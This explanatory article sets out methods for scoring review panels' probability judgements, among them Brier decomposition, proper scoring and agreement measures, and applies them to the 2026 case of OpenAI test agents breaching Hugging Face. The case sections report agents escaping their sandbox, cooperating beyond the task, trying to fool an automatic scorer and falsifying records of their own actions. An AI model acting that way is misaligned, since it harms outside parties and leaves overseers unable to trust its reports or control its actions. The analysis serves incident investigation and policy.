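# How review panels can give calibrated judgements on contested AI safety incidents

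## What a review panel is asked and how its answer can be scored

A review panel is a group of people who judge an incident or forecast how a court or regulator will judge it. Their answer is not binding. They work from an incident record, meaning the logs, transcripts, interviews and reports that investigators have collected. They usually answer in probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the developer's staff had seen a warning or a 20% chance that a regulator will fine the company. Hospitals, trial lawyers and weather services have used similar procedures for decades, but applying them to AI systems is new.

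An incident is contested when informed parties dispute its facts, cause, classification or seriousness. With AI, they often disagree first about what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses as well as events that caused harm, but note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, describes disagreement over whether an incident requires proven damage, and whether it includes deliberate misuse of a working system or diffuse effects such as job losses. An AI agent that escapes its test environment but does no harm is therefore a serious incident under some definitions and not an incident under others. Panel members who are asked "was this serious?" without an agreed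 definition are answering different questions.

The evidence is also scattered. According to The Future Society, developers know how a model behaves, the firms that deploy it see what it does in the world, and confidentiality clauses stop each from seeing the other's data. Each can plausibly say the harm began elsewhere.

### Why anyone wants a judgement that settles nothing

Regulators are one audience, because they may otherwise have no independent account. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, illustrates this gap with the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU's rules require no independent outside investigation.

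The parties to a dispute can also use a panel to help them settle. Suppose an injured firm claims $10 million and puts its chance of winning at 60%, while the developer puts the firm's chance at 10%. Ignoring legal costs, the firm will want about $6 million to drop the case and the developer will offer about $1 million. If a panel they both trust puts the chance at 30%, they can bargain around a figure near $3 million. The panel can also report in weeks, while a trial may be years away.

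An older argument for giving a review panel no enforcement power is that people will be more candid with it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in safety-critical industries rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer what they know. US law separates the two in accident investigation. The statute quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report from use in a civil suit for damages, so the board can name a probable cause without deciding who pays.

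The United States had an advisory body of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. According to CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, the board had no regulatory or enforcement powers and made recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that its members were dismissed in early 2025. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member successor that also covers AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the new board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it too would have no regulatory role.

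Drawing on their experience as members of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that overseers of AI companies must be able to make binding decisions, not only give advice. Their argument is strong when the aim is to change a company's conduct. It has less force against a panel that produces estimates, because an estimate can be accurate whether or not anyone has to act on it. They also demand that companies reply publicly to advice they are free to reject, which would suit a non-binding panel well.

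### Forecasts and assessments

Organisers can ask a panel to forecast an outcome that will resolve, meaning that a later event or ruling will settle whether the forecast was right. They can also ask it to assess a past event, about which the truth may never come out.

The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 raises questions that call for a forecast and questions that call for an assessment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists among the suit's allegations that the company created a public nuisance and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. "Will the court find a public nuisance by the end of 2029?" calls for a forecast, while "Did OpenAI miss signs that its agents had escaped?" calls for an assessment, with no date by which the answer must be known.

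Panel members can easily confuse whether the company missed the warning signs with whether a court will rule that it did. A court rules on the evidence it admits under the law that applies, and many cases settle before any ruling. A panel member can therefore be 85% confident that the company missed the signs and consistently give only a 35% chance to a ruling that says so. The 35% forecast will be scored when the case ends, but the 85% judgement may never be scored unless a log or witness emerges that settles the question.

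### Three ways to be good, and how they come apart

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If a panel is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability should prove true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. *Reliability* is how consistently different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, give the same answer on the same record.

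A panel can have reliability, calibration or discrimination without the others. If five reviewers each give 90% to the same ten claims and all ten turn out to be false, the reviewers are perfectly reliable but very badly calibrated. (A single false claim would not show this, since a well-calibrated reviewer who says 90% is wrong one time in ten.) A panel that knows developers are at fault in three cases out of ten, and answers 30% every time, is reliable and well calibrated but cannot tell which developers are at fault. A panel that gives 60% to every true claim and 55% to every false one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. If two reviewers always split, one giving 90% and the other 10%, their average of 50% is well calibrated when half the claims are true, even though they never agree.

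Real forecasters show the same separation. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but badly overstated the chance of rain.

Poor calibration is more forgivable than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, in training material on forecast verification, point out that a statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve discrimination. If claims a panel rated 80% likely have proved true only half the time, an organiser can read its "80%" as 50%. But this correction requires a track record, which a panel convened for one incident doesn't have.

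The terms "reliability" and "resolution" can mislead because each has two meanings. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, and "resolution" to mean discrimination. In research on human reviewers, "reliability" means agreement, and in forecasting tournaments, a question's "resolution" is the event that settles it.

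### The Brier score

The commonest measure of a probability forecast takes the stated probability *p*, subtracts the outcome *y* (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if not), squares the difference and averages over all the claims:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect panel scores 0, a panel that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a panel that is certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

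Take ten claims to which a panel gives 80%, of which seven prove true. The seven cost 0.04 each and the three failures 0.64 each, 2.20 in all, so the Brier score is 0.22. On its own that number is hard to read. It becomes clearer in three parts, a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in a few lines. Put all the claims with the same stated probability *p* in one group, and let *q* be the share of them that proved true. The average penalty in the group is

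*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is the calibration error. Averaging over groups, and writing *b* for the share of all claims that proved true (the base rate), turns the remainder into two further terms:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *q*)² − average of (*q* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

This is miscalibration minus discrimination, plus a base-rate term that depends on the questions and not the panel. Each group counts in proportion to its number of claims. For the ten claims above, miscalibration is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, discrimination is 0 because the panel gave every claim the same number, and the base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

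The base-rate term is also a benchmark, since it equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a useful forecaster should beat this score. This panel does not, scoring 0.22 against 0.21, although the comparison is a little unfair because nobody knows the base rate in advance.

Suppose the panel had also assigned a 20% probability to each of ten more claims, and one proved true. The second row of the table shows the result, and the third row shows something less reassuring.

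| Claims | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 80%, seven true | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The same ten, plus ten at 20%, one true | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The same twenty, with the second ten reworded as their opposites | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the third row, each of the ten claims at 20% is replaced by its opposite at 80%, so "the staff saw the alert" becomes "the staff did not see the alert". The panel now gives 80% to twenty claims, and sixteen prove true. Its beliefs and Brier score are unchanged, but its calibration is now perfect and its discrimination is zero. Merkle and Hartman identify this problem in tournaments that mix questions on elections, wars and markets, where the order of the answers is arbitrary and the base rate means little. Their remedy is to average the split over many possible ways of labelling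 the answers. Questions about an AI incident are just as mixed, so the total score is more trustworthy than the separate figures for calibration and discrimination.

The other difficulty is the small number of questions. A perfectly calibrated panel would see seven or fewer of its ten 80% claims come true about one time in three, so the 0.01 in the first row is no evidence of overconfidence. Judging calibration with much confidence takes dozens of resolved questions, and one incident seldom yields that many.

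### Why honesty pays

Brier's complaint was that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" by choosing the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. A scoring rule that removes this temptation is called *proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her true belief.

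The proof for the Brier score reuses the algebra above. Let *q* now stand for what a panel member really believes and *p* for what she writes down:

Expected penalty = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A member cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

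Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome removes an incentive to overstate. If organisers scored by the plain distance, the same member would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Other rules also remove this incentive. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts that Winkler and Murphy had listed the logarithmic and spherical rules alongside the Brier score by 1968, and that Jochen Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper score splits into calibration and discrimination in the same way.

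Some natural-looking adjustments can make a proper score improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this is generally true of a "skill score", which restates the result as a percentage improvement over a reference forecast such as the base rate. For the Brier score, though, the gain from hedging shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate. An organiser can safely publish skill scores but should not base pay on them. The proof also assumes that the member cares only about her score, which is unlikely to hold when her employer is under review.

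### Measuring agreement

Organisers can measure reliability on the day a panel reports, because it doesn't require a known outcome. Raw percentage agreement overstates reliability, since two people who call almost everything "minor" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*Po* − *Pe*)/(1 − *Pe*), where *Po* is the observed agreement and *Pe* the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed. If two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 incidents and each calls half of them serious, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80; if each calls only ten serious, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*,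 therefore warn against comparing kappas across studies. For numerical answers such as probabilities, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between ratings of the same case. It can describe a single reviewer or the average of several, and the two values can differ widely. If cases and reviewers contribute equal variation, it is 0.50 for one reviewer and 0.83 for the mean of five. Both measures need cases that differ. If five reviewers agree completely by answering 90% for every case, both formulas give zero divided by zero.

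## One disputed incident and its reviewers: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

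How serious the incident was depends on whether one counts only the known harm, which was slight, or also the agents' deep access to Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security firm Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests, and had altered none of its public models. But OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

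Few people dispute this outline. The disagreement is about why the incident happened, what kind of failure it was and how much it should worry people. Within eleven weeks of OpenAI's announcement, four sets of reviewers had given non-binding answers: a small team of outside investigators, OpenAI itself, a United Nations scientific panel, and three academics who thought the UN panel had misread the case.

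### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days, and each time new data led them to revise their findings substantially.

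The two sides agreed in advance on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, what reasoning they produced, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. Six of these resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test's design. It also chose the period to cover, 26 June to 13 July. By its account, those are the dates when a model first took administrator control of an internal software service and when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place.

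Much of the current dispute falls outside those limits. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Their scope also excluded earlier episodes in May and the agents' spread through OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had warned readers not to expect a comprehensive search for root causes, and noted that METR had been explicit about this. The best-placed outsiders therefore gathered little evidence on whether OpenAI missed warning signs, as California's lawsuit alleges.

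The investigators had generous but limited access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model's summaries might be too charitable to the agents, and that the team could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them. METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can check by hand.

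METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. This is less troubling than it sounds, since the team used the models for the investigation itself. A more serious pressure, which the investigators acknowledge in a footnote, is that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The team knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions but say this pressure affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, and readers can't tell which sentences it affected.

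OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the start that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least see where the gaps are. One gap concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which bears directly on the cause. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response.

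The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their reading, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Many of the tasks were impossible (roughly 30–40%, according to the test's designers), and METR argued that an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat.

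The investigators found concealment, with a qualification. At least 96 transcripts showed clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in what looked like small trials. Whenever the investigators saw agents give a reason for tampering, the reason was to deceive the scorer, not people. The team called its answers preliminary and expressed its main doubts in phrases such as "cannot rule out" rather than as probabilities. That is normal for an investigation, but it leaves few judgements that anyone could score for calibration.

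### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI published its technical report the same day. The METR team had not seen it beforehand and had no remit to confirm what was in it. OpenAI had also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. It stressed that the models were running without its product safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability, and that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release. It also said its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR had not investigated that claim but thought it likely that one of those safeguards, the filters for hacking activity, would have blocked many of the actions. Even if OpenAI and METR are both right, this is reassuring about OpenAI's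 products but has little bearing on whether the company was careful enough in its laboratory, where it had chosen to switch those safeguards off.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about the warning signs, and its chronology is the best public evidence on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and found another improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out again on 8 July.

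OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board at the time, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so the chronology deserves considerable trust. The phrase about hindsight deserves less, because whether the staff should have acted on what they knew in June is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI has a stake in the answer.

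OpenAI supplied METR's data, so the agreement between the two August reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, and their differences are more informative. OpenAI wrote that the agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR thought that finding solutions was a lesser motive, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks could not be solved. OpenAI's account describes agents trying too hard to solve a problem, while METR's describes them trying to fake the result. The reports also differ on smaller points. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, while METR mentions two that worked, though both figures could be correct.

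Elsewhere on its website, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and predicted that many other developers' models would soon have similar abilities.

### The UN panel reads it as misalignment

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The panel is an advisory body and, according to its *FAQ*, sets no rules and prescribes no policy. On 21 September it issued an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

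The panel calls a capable system misaligned when its actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. It distinguishes this from mistakes made out of ignorance, which usually become less common as a system grows more competent, whereas a misaligned system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The panel applies this distinction to OpenAI's agents in a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The agents pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

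This was only part of the panel's reading, though critics have sometimes treated it as the whole. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" and the immediate lesson. It then describes a more serious worry, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

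The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It presented the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which is a weaker claim than calling it an instance. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Leaving out a probability is defensible, since nobody has a base rate for such an event. But readers cannot tell whether the typical member would put the chance at 1% or at 30%, which would justify very different policies.

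The panel did no investigation of its own, relying instead on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Its evidence is weakest on the role of training, where its conclusion is most important, because METR had agreed not to examine that. The press release refers to agents that conceal their actions but omits METR's qualification that, in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is less alarming than hiding things from their overseers.

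### Who funds the panel and who sits on it

Critics had questioned the panel's independence before it took up the case. In July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden observed that the panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' declarations of interest (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The researchers said the missing disclosures were not evidence of capture, but they wanted itemised declarations and a standing committee that could require members to step aside.

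Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. This partly addresses one of the Umeå group's worries, that governments might filter the panel's conclusions as they do the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The disclosure rule does not address the complaint about openness, because members can disclose their interests to the UN without readers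 seeing them.

Some of the trouble goes back to the panel's founding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the rules of procedure open. On the climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

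The members' connections could bias them in different directions. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news agency report, lists among the nominees a research head at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, and a scientist at Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. Kahl (2026) points out in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a personal newsletter post, that Bengio leads an AI safety research project with money from a British programme whose advisory board he joined. Kahl objects that nobody checks how such roles fit together, even if each is acceptable on its own. Scientists who work on alignment may also gain funding when policymakers treat an incident as an alignment failure, although most of them were concerned about such failures long before this case.

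The critics also have connections, which they disclose. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå researchers' criticism, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### The case for calling it corporate misconduct

Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), answered the brief on 6 October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel moved the blame from a company to a machine. In their view, the system did not fail, because harmful shortcuts followed logically once OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the norms weak or unenforced. They also object to the choice of case, because starting from an "agentic" incident presumes that the problem is specific to agents, when it may be a familiar failure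 of secure design and oversight.

Tucker and colleagues want liability instead of technical remedies. The panel had accepted that civil liability is an established way to make firms bear the costs of unsafe activity, but it saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without contested predictions of catastrophe. They also suspect that the industry profits from stories about startling machine behaviour, because such stories advertise how powerful the machines are. If they are right, OpenAI's "warning shot" was partly promotion as well as a confession.

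Tucker and colleagues also object to the way METR and the UN panel drew conclusions about motives from text the agents had produced, either as reasoning or as messages to one another. The three academics argue that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should read intentions into it. The UN panel had said in a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but the academics think it broke its own rule, for instance by writing that agents "willingly" risked their own reward for the group. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, made a similar complaint about a podcaster's talk of "AI civilisations".

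This objection weakens some findings much more than others. The number of agents that took part, the systems they entered and the falsified records do not depend on what the agents meant. The claims that they recognised the attack as out of bounds, or cared about the scorer more than the answers, depend heavily on what the agents wrote. That text can still be useful evidence even if it does not reveal what an agent thinks. If agents that write about faking a record tend to go on to fake it, the writing helps to predict what they will do. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case against moral words such as "lying" and "sacrifice", which add a judgement of character that the logs cannot support.

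The critics claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. But according to METR, the instructions limited agents to one specified weakness in each target and stated that they would fail if they used another approach. The agents tried extremely hard to get round this rule, which fits the UN panel's definition of misalignment. However, OpenAI had never set up the check that would have enforced the rule, which fits the critics' description of weak norms.

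Both readings can therefore be true, because misalignment concerns how the system behaved relative to its instructions, and misconduct concerns what its makers owed to others. The UN panel itself attributed the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and access. Recorded Future similarly described both a breakthrough in capability and a failure of control, while noting that human attackers already used most of the techniques. More evidence could settle whether the agents were after answers or the scorer, and what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, but further logs from OpenAI's servers are unlikely to settle which label should come first.

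### Which reviewers answered what

The table sorts the disputed points by type. "Yes" marks an answer, good or bad, and "in part" marks one that is indirect or incomplete. California's finding that the breach fell below its reporting threshold is a further classification, which none of the four tried to make.

| Type | Point of dispute | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | UN panel | Tucker and colleagues |
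|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | What did the agents do from 26 June to 13 July? | Yes, from transcripts and messages | Yes, from its own records | In part, from others' accounts | No, they dispute the interpretation |
| Fact | Did OpenAI miss early signs? | No, out of scope | Yes, some signals could have led to earlier action | In part: failures in monitoring and response | In part: a failure of oversight |
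| Cause | Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Yes, mainly to learn how to fool the scorer | Yes, to solve their tasks | Yes, in pursuit of a goal nobody had assigned | Yes, because of how OpenAI set up the test |
| Cause | Did training produce the behaviour? | No, out of scope | In part, among its lessons for alignment | Yes, current methods can produce such goals | In part: training is one of several corporate choices |
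| Classification | What kind of failure was it? | In part: "misaligned behavior", with no verdict on security | In part: lessons for both security and alignment | Yes, misalignment together with poor security | Yes, corporate misconduct |
| Seriousness | How grave was it? | In part: scale of the agents' activity, not of the security damage | Yes, a "warning shot" | Yes, one of the clearest warnings yet | In part: grounds for liability, but the alarm is overdone |
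| Forecast | How likely is a severe loss of control? | No | No | No, it declined to estimate | No, they reject it as a basis for action |
| Forecast | How will a court or regulator rule? | No | No | No | No |

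## Writing the questions and collecting the estimates

The reviewers of the Hugging Face breach answered mostly in words rather than numbers. Some of the questions they considered, such as whether the incident was really misalignment, cannot be given a probability as worded, because people who agreed on every fact could still answer them differently. An organiser who wants estimates that can be scored later has to fix such questions before convening the panel.

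### The clairvoyance test

The usual check on a question's wording is to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but has no opinions. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what any of its words mean. The decision analyst Ronald Howard popularised this check, which people in his field also call the clarity test.

A clairvoyant couldn't answer "Did OpenAI miss the warning signs?" without asking what counts as a sign and what counts as missing it. "By 8 July 2026, had anyone with authority to stop the test read a report that agents had reached the internet?" is much closer to a question the clairvoyant could answer without asking for definitions.

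A question can ask for a number and still be unclear. According to the news site The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The question "How many such incidents will happen next year?" is unclear because the clairvoyant would have to ask which acts count as deliberate. She could answer "How many will METR's next report list?" by reading the report. That question can be scored, but answering it partly means forecasting METR's judgement, just as answering a question about a lawsuit partly means forecasting the judge's.

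"Was this misalignment?" needs more work. Given the UN panel's definition, the clairvoyant would ask how consistently an agent's actions must serve a conflicting goal, and what it means for an agent to have a goal. Most of the factual dispute underneath fits into five narrower questions:

1. Did OpenAI's written instructions forbid the agents to complete a task by any route except the specified weakness?
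2. Did more than half of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack write, before first acting against Hugging Face, that the attack was outside their task?
3. Did any agent write that it meant to hide its activity from OpenAI's staff, and not only from the automatic scorer?
4. Had OpenAI put the main model through every stage of safety training that it used for its latest public model?
5. If OpenAI ran the test again with 1,000 agents and only solvable tasks, would at least ten of them attack an outside system?

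METR's findings answer much of the first question and give partial evidence on the next two. OpenAI knows the answer to the fourth. The fifth passes the test less clearly, because it passes only if there is a fact about what would happen in an experiment that might never be run, especially as OpenAI has deactivated the main model. A question can therefore pass the test even if nobody will be able to score the answer.

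The second and third questions are about what agents wrote, not what they recognised or intended. This wording should suit Tucker and colleagues as well as reviewers who are willing to read intentions into such text.

The UN panel and its critics could agree on all five answers and still differ over which label should come first, because the remaining dispute is about words and values. OpenAI's own use of the word "misalignment" does not settle that dispute. Its technical report has a section of lessons for alignment, with a heading on how persistence "can amplify misalignment", but a company can accept the term and still deny negligence. A panel can vote on such matters or explain its reasons, but it cannot usefully give a 70% chance that the company deserves most of the blame, because no event would show whether 70% was too high.

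Organisers can still derive a label from the panel's answers by setting a rule in advance. For example, they might agree to call the incident misalignment if the answers to the first two questions are yes. The panel then estimates facts, and anyone who disagrees with the label can challenge the rule.

### How a definition decided California's answer

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as the news site Mission Local reported. He was judging whether the breach fitted a definition, although his statement sounds like a judgement that it was minor.

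The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four branches. Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or bodily injury from loss of control, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The clairvoyant could easily answer these three and, based on everything known about the breach, she would answer no to each.

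The fourth branch requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against this wording in July. They thought that the model had arguably used deception and that the breach arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk looked hardest to show, because little money was lost and nobody was hurt. They concluded that it was unclear how the law applied, a weaker conclusion than Snow's.

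The evidence on deception grew sixteen days after the hearing, when METR published its account of agents falsifying their own records. But even complete logs would not settle whether fooling an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer, because that depends on how one reads the law.

The phrase about catastrophic risk fails the clairvoyance test for a more basic reason. A clairvoyant would know which catastrophes will happen and would not need probabilities, so she could not say how much an incident "increased" a risk. Organisers would have to replace the phrase with a question about an event, such as whether an AI agent acting without human direction will do more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2030. That is a good forecasting question, but it differs slightly from the one in the statute.

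Small changes of wording matter too, so a panel should work from the enacted text of the law. Mission Local summarised the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", which would exempt the breach because it began in a test. But the enacted text exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question, so the breach may not be exempt.

It should also estimate the elements separately, because the fourth branch requires all of them at once. Suppose a member gives 70% to deception, 80% to the evaluation requirement if there was deception, and 30% to increased catastrophic risk if the other two are met. Her probability that the branch applies is

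0.70 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.17

A member who gives a single overall figure may easily say 50%, since the story sounds plausible at each step.

Other definitions would have produced the opposite answer. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the bill passed, records that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI later called for the law to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The breach clearly fits that description. It would probably also qualify under the scheme in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), where loss of developer control triggers escalation even if no one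 has confirmed harm.

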